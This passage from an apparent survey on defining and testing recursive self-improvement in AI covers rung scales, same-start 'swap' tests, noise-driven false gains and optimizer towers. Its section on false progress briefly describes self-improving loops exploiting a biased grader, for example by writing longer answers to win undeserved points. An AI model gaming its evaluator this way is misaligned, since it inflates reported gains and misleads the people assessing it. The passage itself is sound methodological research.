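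Han and colleagues count self-improvement as recursive from a much earlier rung. Their L0 is adaptation that disappears when the system resets, and L1 is a lasting gain in ability. At L2, which they call *mechanistic* recursive self-improvement, the system must revise part of its learning process and then use the revision. A robot system that rewrites its reward code and trains on the result qualifies as L2, even if the program that writes the code never changes. L3 requires a controlled experiment showing that the revised process produces better learning than the original.

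The scales also differ in how they treat human help. Suppose a system rewrites its own reward code but needs a person to label each attempt as a success or a failure. Zhou and colleagues would put it at L0, because its lasting changes depend on human labels. Han and colleagues record human help separately, so they could put the same system at L2.

| Account | When self-improvement becomes recursive | Nearest rung | Does it require evidence of a gain? |
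|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The system reuses its own revision of the learning process | 3 | Only at the next level up |
| Duan and colleagues | A kept revision of the improvement mechanism governs later rounds | 3 or 4 | Only for effective recursion |
| Zhou and colleagues | Each revised procedure produces a better system than the last, across tasks | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Past repairs make the improver better, and it then helps to improve itself | 4, with a further round | Yes |

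*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) has a looser standard than any of these. It counts a process as recursive if the accepted changes alter the improvement operation "or its effective search space". This excludes an agent that merely repeats a fixed prompt asking it to reflect. But a newly stored skill can widen what an agent can try next, so some changes on rung 2 might qualify.

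Zhou and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues caution against combining independent dimensions into a single ladder of autonomy. For example, a robot can move from L2 to L3, the top levels of Han and colleagues' scale for robots, without changing, because someone has run the right experiment. It seems better to record separately what changed, whether the change helped, how widely it helped, and how much people contributed. The four rungs cover only what changed.

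### Knowledge that speeds up learning

Suppose the route planner builds an accurate map of one-way streets. It now finds shortcuts faster because it no longer wastes trials on illegal detours. In a sense, it has become better at learning, though its search rule hasn't changed.

Luo and colleagues have a separate category for this, which they call a *later-learning benefit*. To establish one, they would train two identical learners with the same procedure and give only one of them access to the stored knowledge. If L₀ is the starting learner, P the procedure, A the knowledge and J the score after training, the comparison is

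J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)).

Both sides of this comparison use the same procedure, P. To show that the procedure had improved, we would have to compare P with a revised procedure, P′, on the same starting learner. By this standard, the street map and MAML's starting weights are both on rung 2.

But some stored knowledge works as a search rule. Suppose the planner records that detours near railway lines usually save time, and its search routine uses this note to choose where to look. Even if the note is stored in the same file as the shortcuts, it belongs on rung 3 because it changes which detours the program tries.

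The distinction is slight, since the search routine also reads the street map. One difference is that the map helps to plan routes, while the note helps only to find new shortcuts. Researchers disagree about how far to apply this distinction and whether stored knowledge can be part of the improver.

### Tools with two uses

Zhou and colleagues place a component on the task side if the robot uses it to do tasks, even if it also helps the robot improve. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, is therefore on the task side if the robot plans with it. If it serves only as a practice environment, it belongs to the improvement procedure.

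This rule works well enough for robots, because their training code doesn't control their arms, but it works poorly for coding agents. In the Self-Harness loop, the same scaffold solves the tasks and proposes edits to itself. Applied strictly, the rule would count every edit as a change to how the agent does tasks, so the agent could never leave rung 2, however good it became at editing.

Han and colleagues instead classify a change by how the system uses the edited component, and they allow one change to affect both sides. That seems more accurate, though a component's name or location then doesn't determine its rung. A saved robot skill, for example, might contain a grasp or a schedule for running experiments.

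The route planner could use one traffic forecast both to plan the morning's route and to decide where to look for shortcuts at night. A better forecast shortens the route immediately and may also improve the search. To separate the effects, the company could use the new forecast only for the search and keep the old one for planning the route. When two improvers share a world model, Han and colleagues likewise ask the experimenter to specify which of the model's functions the comparison replaces. For a coding agent, the equivalent test would have the new scaffold propose the edits while the old scaffold does the tasks.

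## Stating the criterion exactly and testing for it

An agent that has rewritten its own editing code usually has better tools, more notes and a higher score than before. Any of these could make its next round of improvement go better, even if the agent is no better at improving itself. Luo and colleagues therefore specify which comparison would support each claim about a system.

### The comparisons behind R1 and R2

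Three of these claims don't involve recursion. The first is *behavioral improvement*, in which a changed learner scores higher than the old one on the same test. The second is a later-learning benefit, like the one the route planner got from its street map. The third is *procedure improvement*, in which a revised procedure P′ trains the same starting learner, L₀, to a higher score than P does, that is, J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)), where J is the score after training. Training has a fixed budget, and the system can't alter the test.

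Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. Recursion then requires two further links, R1 and R2, which need a few more symbols:

- F is a record of new failures, and I(F) is the learning procedure that an improver I writes after studying them.
- K₀ and K₁ are the improver's knowledge before and after a series of earlier repairs. I₀ and I₁ are the same improver with K₀ and with K₁.
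- H is a record of further repairs and how they turned out.
- ρ(I₁, H; K) is the improver that results when I₁ revises itself after studying H, with knowledge K to draw on.

When J is applied to a procedure, it means the score of the learner that the procedure produces from L₀. The two links are then:

R1: J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

R2: J(ρ(I₁, H; K₁)(F)) > max{ J(I₁(F)), J(ρ(I₁, H; K₀)(F)) }

Suppose a robot arm learns from the scores that a small program gives its attempts, and a language model, the improver, edits that program. The model has kept notes from 20 earlier repairs, including a warning that a slipping grip can look secure on camera. The arm now drops wet bottles, which is a new problem. To test R1, researchers give the same failure records to the model with its notes and to the model without them. Each version writes a scoring program, and two identical arms train, one with each program.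 If the arm whose program was written with the notes holds 70 of 100 bottles and the other holds 60, the system meets R1.

For R2, the model revises itself, perhaps by rewriting the instructions that tell it which failures to look at first. It does this twice from the same starting point, once with its notes and once without. Each revised model writes a scoring program for the wet bottles, and two more arms train, one with each program. Suppose the arm from the revision with notes holds 78 bottles and the arm from the control, the revision without notes, holds 73. The system meets R2, because 78 is higher than both the control's 73 and the 70 reached with the unrevised model. If both revisions had led to 78, the notes would not have improved the revision. If the results had been 69 with notes and 65 without, the notes would have helped, but the model would still have done better without revising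 itself.

In the R2 control, the model loses its notes only while it works on itself, so both revisions start from the same parent. This is easy to arrange when the knowledge is stored in a file. If the model learned from past repairs by changing its weights, restoring the old weights would also change the model under revision, and Luo and colleagues leave open how to design the control in that case. The failures in F also have to be unlike anything the improver has learned from, or it could pass by reusing an old fix.

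A system can meet these conditions even if humans set its goals and a fixed recipe trains the improver on its own repair history. But an improver whose code changes every round meets neither condition if a designer makes the changes, or if they come from a search that learns nothing from earlier rounds.

R1 alone shows that something the system learned and kept made it better at improving. R2 also shows that the system can apply this knowledge to itself. Testing both on a real robot requires training four learners per repetition, which Luo and colleagues estimate would take about 1,200 practice attempts, not counting evaluation and resets. They found no physical system with a controlled result for either link.

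### A rival criterion based on work

*From Grind to Grasp* instead measures how much work an improvement takes. It tests the whole system, including its stored knowledge and current state of development. A system shows *positive recursive gain* if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or that can use the same work and outside information to make a larger improvement that its producer could not make.

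Write w(r, q) for the least work that a system in state r needs to achieve an improvement of size q, with a fixed limit on outside hints. If a system in state r₀ helps to produce one in state r₁, the work-saving version of the condition is

w(r₁, q) < w(r₀, q).

Suppose q is a 10% cut in a system's current error rate. One system needs 1,000 steps of computation to find a change that achieves this, its successor needs 700, and the next successor needs 500. *From Grind to Grasp* calls this recursive improvement if the gains continue over several generations while the evaluator, the boundary around the system and the way of counting work stay the same.

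Each improvement is measured against the system that made it. With a fixed target such as 90% accuracy, a system already at 89% would look like an excellent improver only because it had little left to do. The old system must also have contributed to the new one, which researchers can check by replacing a part of the old system and seeing whether this changes how the successor is produced. Copying a part unchanged into the new system doesn't count as a contribution.

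The savings can't continue forever if the size of improvement stays the same. If every success takes at least one step, a chain that starts at 1,000 steps can have at most 999 reductions. A longer chain requires a different size of improvement or a different limit on hints.

This criterion and Luo and colleagues' classify some ordinary systems differently. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a program that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it sorts the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so later searches are shorter. The program shows recursive gain for several consecutive rounds. But its rule for searching and sorting never changes, and no part of it revises a learning procedure, so it meets neither R1 nor R2. On Luo and colleagues' ladder, the sorted groups are at most a later-learning benefit.

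They can also disagree about time savings. Suppose the language model's notes let it find the same scoring program in half the time. That could be recursive gain, but R1 compares results, and the results would be equal given ample time. A shorter time limit might reveal the difference.

A system that met R1 and R2 once and then stalled would meet Luo and colleagues' criterion but not the one in *From Grind to Grasp*, which requires gains over several generations. R1 and R2 are stricter about what caused a gain, because their controls remove only what the improver has learned. In *From Grind to Grasp*, tracing a successor's advantage to something it inherited requires a separate test.

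The starting point causes the largest disagreement. In R1, both versions of the improver work on identical learners. In a test for recursive gain, each system works on itself, so the difficulty of its remaining improvements matters.

### Why a single run can't show that the improver got better

Suppose a self-improving coding agent starts with a score of 20 out of 100. It gains 40 points in its first round of self-improvement, 24 in the second and 12 in the third. An improver that gets better every round could produce these shrinking gains, even though it seems to be getting less effective.

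Say that on a fixed budget the original improver removes half of the agent's remaining errors. After one round the revised improver removes 60% of them, and after two rounds it removes 75%. This table shows how many points each version would add from each starting score:

| Starting score | Original improver | Improver after round 1 | Improver after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 (observed) | 48 | 60 |
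| 60 | 20 | 24 (observed) | 30 |
| 84 | 8 | 9.6 | 12 (observed) |

The run produces only the three observed cells, where the gains shrink because the agent has fewer errors left to fix. Within each row, the starting point is the same, and the newest improver adds 50% more than the original.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this the diagonal problem and prove that more runs won't solve it. If a system's state always determines which improver it has, any number of runs, from any starting points, will fill in only the diagonal cells. An account in which the improver makes no difference fits such data equally well. For the coding agent, that account would be that any improver adds 40 points to a score of 20, 24 to a score of 60 and 12 to a score of 84.

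The opposite mistake is also possible. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system has two states, A and B, and both score zero. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 when the system starts in A and 0.8 when it starts in B. If researchers observe an earlier improver at A and a later one at B, the later one looks eight times as good, though it is no better. Comparing only systems with equal scores wouldn't prevent this mistake, because A and B have equal scores.

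The proof assumes that one could attach any improver to any system, and that the system's state fully determines its improver. Real loops involve some chance, so two runs may reach the same system with different improvers, which would provide some of the missing information. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits come close to meeting the second assumption.

The criteria also give different results in the two-state example. A system that moves itself from A to B can then make a larger improvement with the same resources. That can count as recursive gain, even though its improver is no better than before. For the coding agent, the result depends on what counts as a comparable improvement. If it means removing half of the remaining errors, the agent probably needs less work each time. If it means adding 20 points, an agent at 84 can't do it. Comparing the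 improvers from the same starting point would favor the later ones in either case.

*From Grind to Grasp* therefore seems the better guide to whether the next improvement will require few resources. Researchers need to hold the starting point fixed to find out whether the improver itself is better.

### Same starts, frozen improvers and equal budgets

The same-start test, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test, supplies the missing cells:

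1. Make identical copies of one starting system.
2. Let the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver on another, with equal budgets.
3. Score the resulting systems on tasks that played no part in either improver's choices.
4. Repeat the comparison, because one pair of results may differ by luck.

R1 is a test of this kind in which the improvers differ only in what they have learned from repairs. The ignition test on AIDE² was another, and its two improvers were the human-engineered agent and a discovered agent.

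The copies must be identical, which is stricter than having equal scores. For a robot, Han and colleagues would start both learners with the same policy, memory and normalization statistics, the numbers that put sensor readings on a common scale. The improver's own code, parameters and notes move with it.

The proposed test has two versions. In a *common-data* comparison, both improvers get the same recorded experience, such as 500 attempted grasps, and the result shows how well each one uses it. In an *interactive* comparison, each improver collects its own 500 grasps, so the result also depends on how well it chooses experiments.

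An improver that beats its predecessor from one starting point may not beat it from another. For example, an improver that has learned to trim an agent's overgrown collection of tools might do worse than its predecessor on a new agent that has no tools to trim. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether their result concerns a single start or an average over a declared set of starts. Beating the predecessor also doesn't show that the original run made steady progress, since a later improver can be better from a common start even if the run that produced it went badly.

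A *frozen-improver control* repeats the whole run with the original improver throughout. The hypothetical coding agent's score goes from 20 to 60, 84 and then 96 when its improver changes, but would go from 20 to 60, 80 and then 90 in the control. Changing the improver therefore adds six points after three rounds. This may be the more useful comparison for someone who only wants a better agent.

But from the third round on, the two improvers are working on different agents. The improver that trims tools could do better in this comparison because it appears just when there are tools to trim, and still do worse than the original improver if both started from the original agent. The control also doesn't show which piece of acquired knowledge made the difference. Luo and colleagues use the frozen-knowledge controls in R1 and R2 to identify that.

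An *equal-budget comparison* shows whether the loop was a good use of resources. The baseline might be the starting system, keeping the best of many attempts, or a fixed improver that makes the same number of proposals. Without such a baseline, extra search can be mistaken for self-improvement, which was one of the problems with Qu and Lu's fivefold gap. Equal numbers of proposals can still involve very different amounts of text, computation or time, so Chen and colleagues want researchers to name the quantity they matched. Even a loop that beats its baseline may have used the same improver throughout.

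The result can also depend on when the scoring happens. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Sneha and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on their own corrected answers to math and coding problems. They made three candidate updates from each starting model, chose the best on one set of questions, and scored all three on another. They then updated each candidate once more by the same method. In 32 runs with two models, the chosen updates scored 0.02 points above the unchanged model on average. After one more update, they were 1.76 points below it.

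Nearly all of that drop came from one of the two models, Llama-3.2-3B. Follow-up experiments didn't establish that the first update caused the later loss, since the training method may do damage whenever it runs. The result suggests that a same-start test that stops after one round could favor an improver whose successors do badly in the next, but it isn't evidence about improver gain because the improver was fixed.

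Dutta and colleagues also kept the unchanged model as a baseline. This is a sensible addition to a same-start test, because an improver that lowers its learner's score by two points will beat one that lowers it by five.

### How useless changes can look like progress

A loop can show steady gains even when none of its changes help. Chen and colleagues imagine a loop that scores a starting system and then N proposals, all as good as the original. The scores differ only by chance, and the loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version.

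The loop accepts a proposal only if its score is the highest so far. Since all the versions are equally good, the first proposal has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the second has a one-in-three chance of having the highest of three scores, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The reported score rises too. With 99 proposals and normally distributed errors, the expected gain is 2.51 standard deviations of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, a loop that has made no real improvement will show an average gain of about five points. On an independent test with unbiased errors, its average gain is zero.

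AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites. Under these assumptions, noise alone would produce about four acceptances, so the count is weak evidence that the rewrites helped. The gains on four benchmarks not used in selection are much better evidence.

Real loops can do better or worse than this calculation. It assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, but loops usually reuse the same test tasks, so the scores of different versions share some of their error. If they shared all of it, the loop would never accept a useless change.

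Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often agents that revise their own scaffolds accept changes that make them worse. In tests with two language models and three benchmarks, when a loop accepted every change with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were worse than the versions they replaced.

Their alternative, TRUST, accepts a change once the evidence that it does no unacceptable harm passes a threshold. It also limits the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted over the whole run, and accounts for reusing the same test tasks. TRUST cut the average share of inferior changes to 2.78% and ended with higher scores than the other statistical rules in the study, which can be so cautious that they reject useful changes. The program that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout,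 so Gao and colleagues improved how changes were selected but did not show that the system had become better at proposing them.

Picking the best of even a few candidates can create a false gain. In a small check with eight starting models, Dutta and colleagues found that choosing and scoring updates on the same results added 2.09 points when there were three candidates. The same can happen with improvers, so a team that tries 20 revised improvers from a common start and reports the best one needs to test that one again on new tasks.

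New tasks don't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the grader that selected the changes. Suppose the selecting grader overrates long answers, and the loop learns to write longer ones until this adds six undeserved points. If the final grader has half that bias, three of those points will remain in the final result. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that the false part of the gain is λ times the growth in the bias, where λ is the extent to which the final grader shares it. They cite an experiment in which the share of a model's answers passed by its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that exactly matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%.

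### How often researchers run these tests

In a census separate from Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues also counted how often papers report such tests. They searched the preprint server arXiv up to October 17, 2026, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working improvement loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of these, the authors called their own system recursively self-improving.

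Only 26 of the 90 papers claimed a better improver. They reported these comparisons:

| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budget not stated | 3 |
| Changing improver against frozen improver | 7 |
| Another related comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 26 papers, 23 included a comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those. Only four papers used the design that can isolate a gain in the improver. In one of them, on MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of a system, and the original improver added 4.9 to an identical copy. Some of the other comparisons froze an evaluator instead of the improver, or used a different method as the baseline.

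Chen and colleagues were strict about identical starts. They reclassified two comparisons that both sets of codes had counted as same-start tests, one because inherited research notes carried pieces of solutions into the new tasks, and the other because the agent that did the tasks had moved along with the improver.

Repeated runs were also uncommon. Only 20 of the 90 papers (22%) reported running the full loop at least twice and independently testing the results. Most of the others reported a single run or didn't say how many runs there were, so their gains could reflect one lucky run. Repeating a run takes a lot of compute when it involves training models, but the same-start tests are missing mainly because of how the experiments were designed, and more runs of the same loop wouldn't supply them.

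A language model did the census's first round of classification, and humans checked only part of it. One person independently classified 30 randomly chosen papers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements between that person and the model, siding with the person in 174. In that sample, 14% of self-described recursive systems had at least two independently tested runs, so the census's figure of 22% may be too high.

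The count of four is more reliable, because a separate coder who hadn't seen the earlier classifications examined every paper that claimed a better improver. Four is still a small number, and Chen and colleagues estimate the underlying share at between 6% and 34%. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, and the census covers only what authors reported. A paper without a same-start test may describe a system with a better improver, but readers have no good way to tell.

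Chen and colleagues also checked 20 well-known papers on self-improvement, 18 of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only the paper on STOP compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets.

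## How many levels a definition should require

A route planner can improve its learning procedure by changing how it looks for shortcuts. If a fixed routine produces that change, the planner's source of improvements stays the same however well the planner learns. Its designers could add a component that revises the routine, but that component would then be fixed, and revising it would require another, and so on.

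Every stack of improvers that anyone builds has a top level that nothing in the stack improves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, argue that adding a system to improve the improver only moves the problem up a level. A definition that requires a system to improve its improver therefore needs either a justification for the number of levels it requires or a way to do without the stack.

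### Depth and length

The *depth* of a self-improving system is the number of levels above the learner that change. Its *length* is the number of rounds of improvement it goes through. AlphaZero trained through many rounds of self-play while its learning procedure stayed the same, so it has great length but a depth of zero. Qu and Lu's system has a depth of two, since both the training script and the search program changed, but a run of 30 trials allowed at most three rewrites of the search program.

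A definition can require depth, length or both. Luo and colleagues' R2 requires depth, and *From Grind to Grasp* requires length. Zhou and colleagues require both, since their definition calls for a series of inherited revisions to the improvement method.

Like a component's rung, a system's depth depends on what counts as the learner.

### Is one changing level enough?

The least demanding definition requires only that a system change its learning procedure and then use the new one. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) comes close to this. It defines recursive self-improvement as improving the improvement procedure so that later rounds work better, and it allows the controller that changes the procedure to stay fixed.

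The case for this answer is that a better learning procedure already makes later gains larger. Once the route planner has a better search rule, its search goes better every night after that. If we care about whether today's improvement helps with tomorrow's, a better search rule is enough.

But this answer would include some ordinary software. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces its error. A number called the step size determines how far they shift, and the training program can adjust it by a fixed rule during training so that later shifts achieve more. This is a lasting change to the learning procedure that increases later gains, but hardly anyone would call it recursive self-improvement. We could require a bigger change, but then the size of the change, rather than the number of levels, would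 separate recursive from ordinary self-improvement.

### Why stop at two?

A stricter definition also requires the improver to change. The route planner's original improver, which varies the search rule at random, could produce better rules for years without getting better at producing them.

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) hold that systems with a fixed improver are self-improving but not recursively so. They distinguish how well an agent does its tasks from its *meta-productivity*, the rate at which it produces stronger descendants with its current improvement method. They suspect that fixed improvers stall because their way of diagnosing failures never changes. An improver that misdiagnoses some kind of failure will keep doing so in every round.

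But this argument applies equally well one level up. If a fixed improver can keep misreading failures, so can a fixed component that revises improvers.

A definition that stops at two levels is still defensible. We want to know whether the system has become better at improving, so the improver has to be among the parts that change. What changed the improver is a separate question. Someone who takes a course in teaching can become a better teacher even if the course is the same every year.

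### Does a fixed top level limit everything below it?

The most demanding definition requires infinitely many levels, because the top level of any finite number is fixed. *MetaGPT* (2023), a paper about teams of software-writing agents, describes the underlying ideal as a system that learns, learns better ways of learning, learns better ways of doing that, and so on "without any limitations except those of computability and physics".

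However, a fixed part needn't limit what the rest can become. A processor's instruction set never changes, but the processor can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was built. *Dalek* makes a similar point about fixed interpreters. A fixed improver that can write any program can, in principle, write any learning procedure, but it can't get better at choosing which one to write.

Requiring infinitely many levels would also make the definition useless, because it would exclude every stack that anyone could build and no experiment could confirm that a system met the requirement.

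### Replacing the stack with self-application

The usual reply to the regress is to use one procedure that can work on itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) puts the contrast in symbols. Let π be an agent's policy (its way of doing tasks), r the feedback it gets, and I the algorithm that updates the policy. An ordinary agent that learns follows

π₍ₜ₊₁₎ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

Here I has no time index because it never changes. A self-referential agent updates both, which we can write as

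(π₍ₜ₊₁₎, I₍ₜ₊₁₎) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ).

The improver I revises itself, so it needs no separate improver above it. The purest example is the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that can rewrite all of its own code.

Self-application might look circular, because the machine seems to rewrite the rules it is using. *Dalek* avoids this by keeping the current rules fixed while the machine builds its successor, and putting the revised rules into the successor. So I₀ produces I₁, and I₁ produces I₂. Each version is the improver of the next, so a hundred rounds of self-application contain as many improvers as a stack a hundred levels high.

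The drawback of self-application is that one procedure has to do very different jobs well. If it repairs robot skills, it also has to be good at repairing procedures, whereas a stack can use a specialized procedure at each level.

A loop can also have no top level even if no part of it modifies itself. Phil Goetz, who writes about AI, points out that two functions that call each other are recursive together, though neither calls itself. Similarly, two AIs that can't modify themselves could keep improving each other.

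Goetz also asks whether the different ways of self-improving form a hierarchy. For example, one logic program might be able to rewrite its facts, a second might also add rules, a third might also delete them, and a fourth might rewrite its logic. Each program might be more powerful than the last, or they might be like general-purpose programming languages, which can all compute the same things. The weakest program could imitate the others if its fixed rules included an interpreter, since it could store new rules as facts and interpret them. The imitation would be slower, so there could be a hierarchy of speed even if all four programs could eventually reach the same results.

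### A toy model of extra levels

*Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) includes a small mathematical model with this kind of hierarchy. It simulates a population in which each individual is a list of numbers, x⁰, x¹, x² and so on. The first number is the individual's fitness. In every generation, each number grows by the value of the next one, plus random noise. So x¹ is the speed at which fitness improves, and x² is the speed at which x¹ improves. The last number changes only by noise, except in a self-referential version where it also grows by its own value.

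The arithmetic is easy without the noise. Suppose the last number starts at 1 and all the others start at 0. Fitness then grows like this:

| Levels above fitness | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 20 |
| Two | 45 | 190 |
| Three | 120 | 1,140 |
| One, adding to itself | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

With each extra level, fitness grows as a higher power of time, and with self-application it grows exponentially. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with noise and selection. The system in every row eventually passes any given fitness, so the number of levels affects only how soon it does. The model has no diminishing returns, so we can't infer from it whether a real self-applied improver would speed up.

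Lu and colleagues prove that selection favors higher numbers at the second level and above only if more than one individual survives each generation. A higher x² raises fitness only indirectly, by first raising x¹, so its benefit is delayed. If there is a single survivor, everyone later descends from it, and it has been selected before its x² has any effect. With several survivors, a line with a high x² can last long enough to pull ahead.

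This is a problem for loops like Karpathy's that keep only the current best version, because they could easily throw away a change whose benefits would come through later changes. One remedy is to score a candidate improver on what it produces rather than on its own task performance.

Lu and colleagues also tested the model on forecasting, where an individual is fitter the closer x⁰ is to the next value of a function. Their average errors were:

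| Function | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

For a straight line, three levels gave over 100 times the error of one level. A line rises at a constant rate, so a second level has nothing useful to learn and only adds noise. The best number of levels depends on the problem, which is a reason not to require many levels in a definition.

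### Towers of optimizers

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, built stacks like this for training neural networks. Let w be the network's weights, f its error and α the step size. At each step i, the program updates the step size and then the weights:

α₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = αᵢ − κ ∂f/∂αᵢ

w₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = wᵢ − α₍ᵢ₊₁₎ ∂f/∂wᵢ

κ is the step size for changing the step size. A person can set it by hand, or another level can adjust it in the same way, and so on, but a person always sets the number at the top level by hand.

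In a test on recognizing handwritten digits, a small network with a fixed step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy after one pass through the data. When gradient descent adjusted the step size, starting from 0.01, the network reached 88.4%.

Taller towers were mainly meant to make the hand-set starting value matter less. Each extra level let that value be roughly ten times smaller without hurting the result, until the benefit ran out at five or six levels. Three or four were enough in practice. Extra levels helped only when the starting value was too small, and every tower did badly when it was above 100.

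The towers weaken the case for requiring infinitely many levels. The top level stayed fixed, but it mattered less as the tower grew, and there was little to gain by revising it once the tower had more than six levels.

They also show why counting levels isn't enough. A tower of three optimizers has depth two, so it meets the stricter requirement above, though it changes only the weights and two step sizes. The program applies the same rule at every level, which is recursion in the programmer's sense, but no level modifies itself.

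### Optimizers that train each other

A *learned optimizer* replaces the hand-written rule for updating weights with a neural network. Another optimizer has to train that network, usually one that people designed. But in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz and several co-authors used a learned optimizer to train new learned optimizers from scratch. They compared this to a compiler that can compile its own source code.

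Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimizer. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that had been training it. At first the optimizers learned slowly or not at all. After several days they matched Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. After ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, they beat Adam tuned separately for each task.

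This is close to Goetz's pair of AIs, since the optimizers improved one another and none improved alone. Progress also sped up as they improved. Metz and colleagues didn't repeat the run with the original random optimizers doing all the training, but those were so poor that such a run would probably have made no progress. The rules for comparing and replacing optimizers stayed fixed, and the final comparison used the kinds of tasks the optimizers had trained on.

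Learned optimizers did not quickly displace hand-designed ones. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata reported in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) that instability and poor generalization still limited the practical use of learned optimizers. Research continues, and in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) a language-model agent develops learnable optimizers from scratch.

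### Two or three levels with a fixed top

Many of the 2026 systems store the improver's methods as written instructions, often called a *skill*. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a skill for improving other agents' scaffolds. The agent decides what to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. A second copy of the agent then applies the same basic operation one level up, revising the skill and judging each version by the agents it produces. The second copy follows its own skill, which nothing revises.

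On new agents, the original skill gained at most 1.1 points. The revised skills gained between 2.2 and 13.8 points, on average 6.9 more than the original. So the agent benefited little from the freedom to organize its own search until it learned how to use that freedom.

Turing Post, an AI newsletter, describes a study in which agents that trained other models had a similar problem. Over 5,111 training runs, they raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%. They had access to a higher level, since they were free to change their training strategy, but they tried a different one in only about 2% of cases. Memory and feedback made them better at carrying out a strategy but no more likely to reconsider it.

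The computation that extra levels take is a good reason to require only a few. A tower of gradient-based optimizers slows down only in proportion to the number of levels, because each level adds a little arithmetic to the same step. But in a system like FreeEvolve, testing one version of the skill takes at least one complete search. If a search takes 20 trials, testing 20 versions takes at least 400, and adding a level that tests 20 ways of revising the skill brings the total to at least 8,000.

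*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses three nested levels. The lowest changes a model's data, scaffold or weights. The next decides the order of these changes and rewrites how the system proposes them. The highest revises the policy for choosing the order. A person can take over any of these roles, so the top level, which no other level revises, may be an engineer.

MetaSkill-Evolve, a system built by Wang, Yan and colleagues, partly applies to itself. It uses the same pipeline of agents to revise task skills on a fast loop and its own improvement instructions on a slower one. It scored 23.54, 16.09 and 1.92 points higher than the bare model on three benchmarks, but those margins include the benefit of having any skills at all. It also outperformed versions that evolved on only one level, which is better evidence that the extra level helps.

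### Metaⁿ: letting the depth emerge

Metaⁿ, by Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, has a fixed improver by design. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), Kim and colleagues think self-editing systems rarely get beyond a depth of about two, because they have to leave part of their editing machinery unchanged to stay stable.

The system therefore uses a single fixed operation, Ω. Ω reads the code and records of the problem solver built so far, then writes a new layer of strategic advice and helper functions on top. It then does the same to the enlarged solver. The system searches over different chains of layers and stops adding layers when they no longer raise its validation score, so the number of layers isn't set in advance.

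Envisioning reports that Metaⁿ beat earlier systems on eight families of benchmarks with two different language models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it was the only system tested to score above zero. That result is little indication of its absolute ability, since the unmodified agent in FreeEvolve already scored 55.4% there, probably because it used a much stronger model. More relevant here, most of the gain from adding layers came from what each layer passed on to the next.

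It is unclear whether Metaⁿ's improver gets better. By Yudkowsky's distinction, Metaⁿ looks like a weakly self-improving process, with a constant improver and a growing body of material. Its "depth" could also be called length, because each layer comes from another round of the same operation. But under Luo and colleagues' R1, an improver with more knowledge counts as a different improver. If Ω writes better layers when it has earlier ones to read, then Ω and its records together may have improved. Researchers could test this by giving Ω the same new solver twice, once with lessons from earlier layers and once without.

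Tall stacks can also lose information, because each layer passes on only part of what it received. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) study this problem in several kinds of system, including Metaⁿ, in *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the final prediction can drift by at most the square root of half the total information lost. If every step loses the same amount, the limit for eight steps is twice the limit for two. Their method for preserving useful information helped more when the information had to pass through more steps.

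### Skill∞: a procedure that revises itself

*Skill^∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies one procedure to both levels. An agent follows a *meta-skill*, a set of instructions for improving other skills. It looks through past attempts, diagnoses what went wrong, writes one or two revisions and tests them. A separate reviewer can reject a revision, and the agent then chooses which version to build on.

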